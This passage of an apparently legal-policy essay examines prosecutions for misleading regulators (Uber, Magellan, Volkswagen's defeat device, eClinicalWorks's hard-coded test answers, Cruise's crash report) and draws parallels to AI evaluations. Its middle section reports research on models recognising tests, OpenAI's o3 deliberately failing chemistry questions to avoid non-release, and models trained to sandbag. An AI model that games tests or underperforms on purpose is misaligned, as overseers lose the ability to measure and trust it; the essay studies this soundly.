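A hacker broke into Uber's stored data in 2014, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, began investigating the company's data security. Uber hired Sullivan as chief security officer in 2015. He presented the company's security program to FTC staff, testified at a hearing about Uber's use of encryption, and supervised at least two of the company's official statements to the agency.

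In October 2016, hackers got in again in much the same way. They downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people, none of it encrypted. Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and some of his staff tracked down the hackers, and the company paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as research and did not mention the download. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

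A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstruction and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony (in this case the hacking). The judge sentenced him to three years of probation. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the convictions in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 29, 2026 (Supreme Court, 2026).

Sullivan's best argument on appeal was that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything, and that the judge should have told jurors they could not convict him for withholding information without finding such a duty. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether he was right, because neither side disputed that Uber itself had a duty to disclose. Under section 2(b) of Title 18, a person who willfully causes someone else to commit an offence is guilty of it too. The court was certain that any juror who thought Sullivan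 had withheld information to obstruct the FTC must also have thought he caused Uber to break its duty.

Under that reasoning, an employee who deliberately makes a company break its reporting duty can be convicted even if the employee had no such duty personally, at least in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. This matters because reporting duties usually fall on the company rather than on named employees.

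### Magellan: a faulty test and a late report

Magellan's LeadCare devices measured lead in blood. One model, LeadCare II, accounted for more than half of all blood lead tests in the United States from 2013 through 2017. A malfunction could make the devices understate the lead level in blood drawn from a vein. Prosecutors said the company discovered this in 2013 and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only after another firm had bought Magellan for $66 million in 2016, according to Raymond (2025). A recall followed in 2017.

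In April 2023, prosecutors charged Magellan's chief executive, Amy Winslow, its chief operating officer, Hossein Maleknia, and its head of quality and regulatory affairs, Reba Daoust. Fortune (2023) reported that the charges included wire fraud and conspiracy to defraud a federal agency. Forkner had faced the first charge and Boeing the second. No jury considered either charge against the Magellan executives, because all three pleaded guilty to other felonies in March 2025. Winslow admitted one count of putting misbranded medical devices on the market, Maleknia admitted two, and Daoust admitted one count of making a false statement.

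The Justice Department's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements* gives the sentences, which a judge in Boston imposed in October and November 2025:

| Defendant | Sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Winslow | One year of home detention | $10,000 |
| Maleknia | Nine months of home detention | $20,000 |
| Daoust | One year of probation, the first six months in home detention | $600 |

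The Justice Department estimated that thousands of children and other patients had received falsely low lead test results. Magellan itself pleaded guilty to violating the food and drug law. It was fined $21.8 million and ordered to forfeit $10.9 million and pay at least $9.3 million to compensate patients, according to the Justice Department's *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices*.

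### How prosecutors proved knowledge

The evidence against Sullivan was much stronger than the evidence against Forkner, mainly because of how each man learned the fact he was accused of hiding. Sullivan led the response to the breach and knew exactly what the FTC believed, because he had recently testified to the agency. He and his team recognized that he "was just deposed on this specific topic" and that the news would "play very badly". Other people had designed the MCAS change, and Forkner learned about it second-hand, from a simulator session and, if the indictment is right, from one conversation with an engineer.

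Sullivan's later conduct also counted against him. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that if he had really thought the bug bounty payment made the hack lawful, the agreement would have described the hack accurately. The false agreement and his false account to the new chief executive are hard to explain unless he knew he had something to hide. There is no comparable evidence of concealment by Forkner. He told a colleague about the simulator session the same day, and he asked the evaluators in writing to delete MCAS, giving a reason he had been using since before the session.

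Sullivan's past work as a federal prosecutor in a computer-hacking unit also counted against him, because it helped show that he knew the break-in was a felony.

No jury heard the Magellan evidence, so its strength is harder to judge. The delay was damaging, since a company that has known about a fault for years cannot easily blame a misunderstanding. The executives had also misled the FDA about how often the malfunction occurred, how dangerous it was and when they discovered it, and lying about the discovery date is evidence that they knew it mattered.

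### When no single employee knows enough

Forkner's defence raises a problem for prosecutors beyond his trial. If it was entirely true, the engineers knew that MCAS had changed, Forkner knew what Boeing had told the evaluators, and nobody knew both. Boeing would then have left a regulator with a false description even though none of its employees had lied.

A company is normally guilty only if at least one employee committed the crime. The collective-knowledge doctrine relaxes that rule by letting courts add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, decided by the First Circuit in 1987. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals. The trial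 judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and other employees knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large organisations divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

The doctrine works better for proving a company's knowledge than its intent. In *Bank of New England*, the offence had to be willful, and the court looked for more than collective knowledge to show that, such as flagrant indifference to the reporting rules. The D.C. Circuit was more sceptical of the doctrine in 2010, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, a civil case about a contractor that had assured the Nuclear Regulatory Commission it had no conflicts of interest. The court threw out a verdict against the company because the jury instructions allowed jurors to combine several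 employees' innocent knowledge and find that the company had a guilty state of mind.

The sceptical view is more persuasive for crimes of deception. Two employees who each know half of the truth may have been careless about talking to each other, but neither has tried to deceive anyone. Pooling what they knew is even less suited to proving conspiracy to defraud, because that crime requires two people to agree on a dishonest aim, and combining their knowledge cannot create an agreement.

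Different offices of an agency can also know different things, and Forkner tried to use that before his trial. He argued that the FAA's certification staff knew about MCAS's wider range, so the law should treat the evaluators as knowing it too. O'Connor refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He wrote that even if the evaluators had to be treated as knowing, a victim's negligence does not excuse fraud, though jurors could consider the FAA's knowledge when deciding whether the information was material. A company that misleads one office of an agency therefore cannot count on being protected by having told another office the truth.

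An AI laboratory could easily have the same problem as Boeing. For example, one team might run evaluations while another writes to the regulator. In January, the evaluation team finds that a model cannot help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In March, after further training, it finds that the model can. The policy team, still working from the January summary, writes to the agency in April that the model cannot. The statement is false, and the evaluation team's logs would prove it. But if nobody on the policy team had seen the March result, and nobody on the evaluation team had seen the letter, no individual would have lied. Prosecutors could rely on the employees' collective knowledge, but they would probably lose because the false-statement offence requires willfulness.

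A few more facts would change the answer. If the head of evaluations read the draft letter and held back the March result so that the letter would go out unchanged, section 2(b) could make that person guilty of causing the false statement, even though the person who signed it did not know it was false. If the policy lead suspected that the result had changed and avoided asking, a jury could treat that as knowledge. In either case, prosecutors would need a record of who received which results and when, much as they needed Forkner's chat.

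Lawmakers can also write offences that do not depend on knowledge. According to the FDLI's *United States v. Winslow*, the government relied on the Park doctrine in the Magellan case. Under that doctrine, an executive with the authority to prevent a violation of the food and drug law can be guilty of it without having known about it. Without that knowledge, the crime is ordinarily a misdemeanor, whereas all three Magellan executives pleaded guilty to felonies. Lawmakers could also require a named officer to certify each report after checking it with the people who ran the tests. In the April example, that officer would either have learned about the March result or have falsely certified that they had checked.

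## Volkswagen and eClinicalWorks: software built to pass the test

Boeing employees misled the FAA about MCAS, but the software itself worked the same way whether or not the FAA was watching. Volkswagen went further and wrote engine software that reduced a diesel car's emissions during a test and let it pollute on the road. In May 2017, two months after Volkswagen pleaded guilty, the US government accused eClinicalWorks, a medical-records company, of preparing its software to give the right answers on one particular test. Much of what an AI developer can tell a government about a model's dangerous capabilities also comes from tests, so a rigged test may be a closer precedent than a misleading email.

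### How the engine software recognized a test

The fullest account of the Volkswagen scheme is the Statement of Facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen accepted as true. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where strict new limits on nitrogen oxides (a group of air pollutants) were about to take full effect. Their supervisors realized that they could not build an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough American buyers, so they decided to cheat on the emissions test.

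A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model in the United States. In the standard emissions test, the car runs on a dynamometer, rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and follows a fixed driving pattern called a drive cycle. The drive cycles were public, so engineers could write software that recognized them. When the software detected a test, the emissions controls worked well enough for the car to pass. At other times the software weakened them, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as US standards allowed.

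The engineers later made the detection more precise. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, because nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. Around 2014, Volkswagen installed the new software in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

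Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, wrote separate software for a larger engine that cleaned its exhaust with a urea solution. When the car was not being tested, it injected less of the solution, so it could go longer between services and carry a smaller tank, which left more room in the trunk.

Volkswagen employees recognized the problem from the start. In May 2006, an engineer warned colleagues by email that a function borrowed from Audi was "pure" cycle-beating and absolutely could not be used in the American cars. When engineers objected again that autumn, the head of engine development told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

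Volkswagen also had a clear duty to disclose the software. Each application to the EPA had to describe and justify every device that changed how the emissions controls worked, and the agency would not certify a car with a "defeat device", a device that weakened the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason. In the Boeing case, by contrast, prosecutors had to rely on the pilots' understanding that they were responsible for reporting changes.

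### How road tests exposed the gap

West Virginia University researchers found the discrepancy by testing three cars on the road in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Two of the cars were Volkswagen diesels of the affected kind, and they emitted up to about 40 times the nitrogen oxide permitted in the laboratory test.

Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014. The California Air Resources Board, which certifies cars for sale in that state, began working with the EPA to get an explanation from the company. The board asked increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests. Volkswagen supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees told the board that driving patterns and technical issues explained the gap. The company also offered software and hardware "fixes" that left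 the real cause in place.

Audi gave false answers about the larger engine too. On March 24, 2015, its employees told the board that cars with that engine did not have the same problem, and the board approved the new models for sale the next day.

The deception collapsed when regulators threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. Supervisors approved a script that would have hidden the software from the California board at a meeting on August 19, 2015. One employee disobeyed it and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device on September 3. It kept publicly denying that the larger engines had one until Audi admitted to the EPA in November that they did.

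### Volkswagen's guilty plea and the prison sentences

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017:

1. **Conspiracy, under section 371.** The agreement had three aims, which were to defraud the United States by obstructing the EPA, to commit wire fraud, and to make false statements in documents required by the Clean Air Act.
2. **Obstruction of justice, under section 1512(c).** As the company prepared to confess, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete files. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.
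3. **Importing goods by false statements, under section 542.** Labels on the engines certified to US customs that the cars met emissions rules.

Boeing's single charge matches only one aim of the first count against Volkswagen, defrauding the United States. Prosecutors could add wire fraud against Volkswagen because the company had lied directly to its customers, selling them "clean diesel" cars that it knew were not clean. They did not have to argue, as in Forkner's case, that deceiving a regulator also cheated the airlines.

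Volkswagen's criminal fine was $2.8 billion. Federal sentencing guidelines recommended at least $17.1 billion, but prosecutors took off about 20 percent for the company's cooperation and then credited it with the $11 billion it had agreed to spend on compensating owners and reducing pollution. Civil penalties of $1.5 billion brought the total to $4.3 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company also accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor. IAV, an engineering company that had helped write the software, agreed to plead guilty and pay a $35 million penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

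Two Volkswagen employees went to prison in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy* reports that James Liang, an engineer, pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy and received 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, an executive, received seven years, according to DW's *VW exec receives seven-year prison sentence*. Fortune (2017) reported that a prosecutor told the court Schmidt had been given chances to tell regulators the truth and that "every time he chose to lie". At that point, five of the eight people US prosecutors had charged were still at large.

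German courts have taken much longer. On May 26, 2025, after a trial of nearly four years, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, the former head of diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, received two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The most senior defendant, a former head of development for the Volkswagen brand, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months. A former department head received one year and ten months, also suspended, according to *Volkswagen Vz Aktie*, a wire report on the finance site boerse.de.

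These convictions are not final because an appeal is pending. A fifth major trial opened in Braunschweig on November 24, 2026, according to idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026). Prosecutors allege, among other things, that six former managers and employees knew about the illegal software and failed in their duty to stop the company from making and selling the cars. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028.

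### eClinicalWorks and the sixteen drug codes

From 2011, the US government paid doctors to switch to electronic medical records. A doctor could receive up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare, or $63,750 over six from Medicaid, but only for using certified software. To get its software certified, a vendor had to declare that the product met the government's criteria and then pass a test conducted by an accredited laboratory.

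One criterion required the software to identify drugs by RxNorm, a standard vocabulary with a separate code for each drug, formulation and dose, so that a pharmacy's computer would read prescriptions correctly. The published test script called for prescriptions for sixteen drugs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, eClinicalWorks typed the codes for those sixteen drugs directly into its software instead of connecting it to the full RxNorm database. The software passed and received its certificate in July 2013. It passed again in May 2015, when the certifying body retested it on the same sixteen drugs.

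In real use, the software sent pharmacies other kinds of drug code. A business partner warned the company in 2014 and 2015 that some of these codes did not match the drug described in the prescription.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued eClinicalWorks in 2015 on the government's behalf. The False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government, lets private citizens bring such suits and keep part of what the government recovers. The Justice Department took over the case and settled it in May 2017 for about $155 million, of which Delaney received about $30 million.

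eClinicalWorks and three of its founders were jointly liable for nearly all of the settlement. A developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor To Pay The Largest Settlement*. The company also agreed to five years of outside checks on the quality of its software. The money did not all relate to the drug codes. The government had alleged other defects too, such as unreliable checks for drug interactions, and kickbacks to customers who recommended the product.

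The case suited a civil claim under the False Claims Act. The government had lost money on doctors who used software that should not have been certified, and the Act allows it to recover three times its loss. eClinicalWorks had made its declaration to a certifying body, not to the health department, but the Act also covers someone who causes another person to submit a false claim. The standard of knowledge is also lower than in a criminal fraud case, because the government only has to prove reckless disregard for the truth, not an intent to defraud. This would have helped the government if the company had argued that its staff honestly thought certification required only passing the published test.

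eClinicalWorks admitted very little. In December 2016, after learning of the investigation, it told the health department that it had not included RxNorm codes in electronic prescriptions before August of that year. That concedes that the feature was missing, but not that anyone typed in the sixteen codes to fool the certifying body. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the company denied the government's allegations and admitted no liability. It described the investigation as being about "technical certification requirements", according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. No court ruled on the facts. The settlement left the government free to bring criminal charges, but none has come to light.

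So the Volkswagen case is much stronger evidence of what a criminal prosecution can achieve. The eClinicalWorks case shows that the government will treat hard-coded test answers as fraud, but not that a jury would agree.

### Why a rigged test is better evidence than a false description

Volkswagen's and eClinicalWorks's software is itself evidence of what its makers wanted, and it is harder to explain away than Forkner's messages, for which his lawyers could offer an innocent reading. Volkswagen's software checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel and changed the emissions controls accordingly. eClinicalWorks's software had a list of sixteen codes that exactly matched the sixteen drugs in a published test.

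The two companies cheated in different ways. Volkswagen's software detected a test and switched to another mode. The eClinicalWorks software, as the government described it, contained the right answers for the test, so it did not need to detect when it was being tested, but it lacked the general ability that the test was meant to measure. Repeating the same test did not expose either method. Regulators found out about Volkswagen because researchers tested the cars under conditions that the software treated as normal driving.

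### Three ways an AI test can mislead

An AI developer could report a misleading evaluation result in at least three ways that resemble these cases. They are ranked here by how strongly each would suggest intent to deceive.

**Training on test material** would usually be the best evidence. Suppose an evaluator plans to send a model 200 dangerous requests and count how many it refuses. A developer that obtained the list could train the model to refuse those 200 but still answer the same requests in different words. This is very close to what eClinicalWorks did with the sixteen drug codes. Someone would have had to get the list and add it to the training data, and the company's records might show who did so and why. But test questions can also enter training data by accident, because many tests are public and developers train models on huge amounts of internet text. A suspiciously good score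 would therefore not be enough without evidence that someone chose to include the questions.

**Choosing weak test conditions** is more ambiguous. A model may complete more tasks if testers give it better tools, more attempts or clearer instructions. A version trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low on a test of dangerous knowledge even though it has that knowledge. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could limit the tools and test only the version that refuses. But every tester has a limited budget, and experts disagree about how much effort is enough. The evidence of deception would be much stronger if the developer had also run a more demanding test, got an alarming score and reported only the reassuring one.

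Developers have already chosen which version of a model to test to get a flattering score. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it differed from the one the company released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tried 27 private variants on the site before the Llama 4 launch. This was far from Volkswagen's conduct, because Meta had labelled its entry experimental and no regulator was relying on the ranking. But it shows how much a score can depend on choices that its readers don't see.

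A model that behaves differently when it appears to recognize a test outwardly resembles a Volkswagen diesel the most, but this behavior is the weakest evidence of the developer's intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected tests, whereas an AI model can learn during training to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone planning it, and its developer may find out only afterwards.

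### Evidence that models recognize tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which ones came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models could often spot a test when asked to look for one, but this doesn't show that they would act differently because of it.

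Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which covers the model's test results and safeguards, reports evidence that the model behaved better when it suspected a test. In about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated set of alignment tests, the model wrote that it might be in a test, and it generally behaved unusually well afterward. When Anthropic's researchers weakened patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with recognizing a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The company still judged the model better behaved than its predecessors, but the experiment suggests that ordinary testing made it look somewhat better than it was.

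Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues found a similar effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by the evaluator Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if the reasoning mentioned a test and more if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognizing tests, though the researchers could not determine exactly how much.

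The same research project produced an example of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. During a chemistry test, o3 came across a document stating that a model that scored too well would not be released. It reasoned that it should get some questions wrong on purpose, and did so. The researchers had built the situation to see whether this could happen, so the result is little evidence of how often a model would do it unprompted.

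By 2026, AI models' recognition of tests had begun to interfere with outside assessments. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment, as Anthropic disclosed in the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026).

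Models that underperform on purpose can be hard to find, even for specialists looking for them. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues set up a contest between two teams. One team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and the other team could not reliably tell which. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task brought out the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

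The models that underperformed in that contest are the closest parallel here to Volkswagen's software, because people trained them to underperform. A developer that trained a commercial model this way and gave its scores to a regulator would have built a defeat device, and the training records could be as damaging to the developer as Volkswagen's code was to Volkswagen.

### When a developer knows the score is misleading

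If nobody designed the behaviour, the comparison with Volkswagen fails at first. Volkswagen intended its code to deceive from the beginning, while a developer whose model unexpectedly underperforms on a test has deceived no one by running it. If the developer reports the score before it has any reason to doubt the result, it has made an honest mistake.

But a person can commit fraud without having designed the software. One of the Volkswagen supervisors joined the company in October 2011, years after others had created the first version of the software. Engineers explained it to him in July 2012, and he told them to destroy the document they had used. He later approved the steering-wheel check, and by 2014 he was helping to hide a scheme that others had started. The latest German trial may test a weaker form of involvement, since prosecutors accuse the defendants of knowing about the software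 and failing to stop the sales.

An AI developer could also mislead a regulator with a test result without anyone having planned to cheat. Suppose a model completes 20 percent of the tasks in a test of hacking ability. The developer's researchers notice reasoning in which the model decides to fail. They find a way to prevent this and rerun the test, and the model completes 60 percent. If the company gives the government only the 20 percent figure as its measure of what the model can do, the report is deceptive even though the company never intended the model to fail. Because the 20 percent figure is a real test result, whether omitting the 60 percent figure is a federal crime depends partly on the rules for half-truths and the duty to disclose.

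Most real cases would be less clear. Volkswagen's engineers knew why their cars polluted more on the road. An AI developer may know only that its model sometimes mentions being tested, which does not show that recognizing the test changed the model's score. The developer could honestly believe that the effect was small, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove from a few transcripts that it didn't believe this. An experiment like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the developer's knowledge easier to prove, because it produces an estimate of the effect and a record that the developer had that estimate.

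This gives companies a reason not to investigate whether their models are holding back. A company that investigates and then says nothing has created evidence against itself, while one that never investigates can say it didn't know. Prosecutors would have to show that the company already suspected what it would find before they could treat its failure to investigate as deliberate avoidance of the truth. A rule requiring developers to check for test recognition and report the result would remove much of the advantage of not investigating.

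## Cruise: an incomplete report of a robotaxi crash

The criminal case against Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), depended on the company's duty to report crashes. On October 2, 2023, one of its driverless taxis ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. Federal rules required Cruise to describe the crash in writing within a day. Its report left out the dragging, and the company later admitted a federal charge over the omission.

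Much of the evidence comes from Cruise's own inquiry. Cruise (2024) released the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation into what employees told the authorities and the engineering firm Exponent's analysis of what the car did. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) pointed out that it documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

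### What the driving system did

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both drove across the intersection toward a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

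Exponent found that until then the robotaxi had accurately tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and that the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planning software did not account for a possible collision between them, and the car kept its speed. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car started braking only 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided her either.

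The car dragged the woman because of an error in its own system. The software's response to a collision depended partly on where the car had been hit, which it worked out from the objects it had been tracking just before. The laser sensors used for this detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software classified a frontal collision as a side impact. As a result, the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled.

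After a stop of less than a tenth of a second, the car drove forward again, reaching 7.7 miles an hour with the woman underneath. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the system detected them only briefly and never identified them as a person's. The car stopped again because it registered a fault when one wheel turned differently from the others. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

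### What Cruise knew by the next morning

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first but ended before the robotaxi dragged her. Its executives spent the night trying to correct the story.

At 3:45 a.m., an engineer posted in an internal chat channel that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths after stopping. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath, and the engineer replied, "I believe so". More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed, and at 6:28 someone posted a 45-second video of it to the channel. All of this happened before Cruise gave any regulator a detailed briefing on the crash.

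Cruise nevertheless kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, although senior communications staff knew by then that this was wrong. The head of communications reasoned that Cruise had given its regulators everything and had no obligation to tell the press. Lying to a journalist is not in itself a false-statement offence, but Cruise had not given its regulators everything.

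### What Cruise told NHTSA

Six Cruise employees briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, by video call at 10:30 a.m. on October 3. They had prepared for questions about the dragging. According to notes from their earlier meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". But they planned to play the full video and wait for NHTSA to ask about it.

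The engineer showing the video was working from home, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recalled that he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody mentioned the dragging. Another Cruise lawyer on the call told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and predicted that NHTSA would have questions when it received the full video.

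Cruise sent that version at 1:40 p.m. and filed its written report at 2:37. A standing order on crashes involving automated vehicles required the report to contain "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", as quoted in NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging wrote the draft and sent it for approval to colleagues, including the deputy general counsel and the lawyer who had noticed the gap in the video. Cruise changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but Quinn Emanuel found that nobody discussed adding the dragging.

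A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates and whether there was any news of the pedestrian. One answered, "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no medical news. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and filed a report stating that there were no updates. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that a lawyer had reviewed it. Cruise did not add the dragging to its crash reports until November 3, after GM had urged it to. A day earlier, it had described the dragging in a separate notice to NHTSA recalling its collision-detection software.

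### What Cruise told California's regulators

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. On the morning of October 3, Cruise emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging, then met with the department at 11:30. The DMV said the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, while all but one of the Cruise participants said they had shown the full version, though with connection problems. A forensic check of the engineer's computer could not determine which account was right. Either way, nobody from Cruise told the DMV in words that the car had dragged someone. One employee later said a colleague had been relieved that the department hadn't noticed. Cruise uploaded the full video for the DMV on October 13.

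A Cruise employee phoned the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, on October 3. He later said he had offered to show the video, but the commission's analyst denied this in a sworn declaration. In a written answer on October 19, Cruise said the car had tried to pull over but did not mention that it had dragged anyone, although the attached video showed the dragging.

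San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the full video on the afternoon of October 3, without technical problems. They asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. This is good evidence that Cruise had no company-wide plan to hide the dragging. It also shows that a regulator's chance of learning about the dragging that day depended on whether an engineer's internet connection was good enough to play the video properly.

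### The penalties

The DMV acted fastest, suspending Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. It did not have to prove intent. The DMV imposed no fine, but its order stopped Cruise's driverless business in California, and within days the company paused driverless operations everywhere. Cruise also recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned and it dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

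Liedtke (2023) reported in *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise* that the utilities commission could have fined Cruise about $1.5 million. Cruise offered $75,000 and settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

On September 26, 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty over the one-day and ten-day reports. The consent order also required Cruise to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. The order's basic two-year term ended in September 2026, though NHTSA could extend it by up to a year.

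The criminal case followed in November 2024. Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement, paid a $500,000 fine, and promised to run a safety compliance program and report on it every year, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Prosecutors announced no charges against individuals. They gave Cruise credit for cooperating, which included publishing its internal investigation, and for ensuring that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. The three-year agreement runs until November 2027 unless prosecutors end it early.

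### The investor suit

Investors also sued GM and Cruise over their public statements. In a March 2025 ruling, the court compared those statements with regulatory records and with the definition of "Level 4". On the car industry's standard scale of automation, a Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular city, and does not need a human to take over.

That comparison gives investors firmer evidence than an argument about optimism, because records can show whether a car needs a human to take over, while people can disagree for years about whether it is "safe" or "advanced". An AI developer sets a similar standard when it defines a dangerous level of capability in its safety framework and then announces that a model is below it. If the developer describes the model differently in government filings, investors can compare those filings with the announcement.

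### How one report became the whole offence

Prosecutors charged Cruise under section 1519 with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. They did not accuse it of conspiracy, and they accepted that technical difficulties had kept NHTSA from seeing the dragging on the call. Section 1519 also covers investigations that have not yet begun, so it could apply even though NHTSA did not open its formal evaluation until October 16.

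NHTSA's instructions made the omission much easier to prove, because the agency had asked for post-crash details and Cruise had left out the most important one. The prosecutors in the Boeing case had no such form to rely on. Without the instructions, Cruise could have argued that it had described the collision truthfully and had only left out what followed. Some of its employees thought the report needed to cover only the collision, but Quinn Emanuel found that hard to reconcile with the wording of the instructions. The U.S. Attorney's Office considered that, given NHTSA's requirements, the omission made the report inaccurate as well as incomplete. No court has tested that view, and four months later the Supreme Court ruled in *Thompson* that a misleading statement is not necessarily false, which would have given Cruise's lawyers an argument against it.

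Prosecutors also did not have to explain the software's behavior. Exponent took until December to establish why the car had moved, but the report was wrong on October 3 whatever the reason. This is probably the most useful feature of the case for AI, because developers often cannot say why a model did something. A duty to report what the model did would not require that explanation.

Intent was the weakest part of the case. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. It found it implausible that Cruise would send NHTSA the full video on the day of the briefings while trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. Cruise could also have defended its written report by pointing out that NHTSA already had the video when the report arrived, so omitting the dragging could hardly have kept it secret. Ten months later,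 Cruise admitted a charge that includes intent. Like Boeing, it accepted in a settlement what prosecutors might have struggled to prove against an individual.

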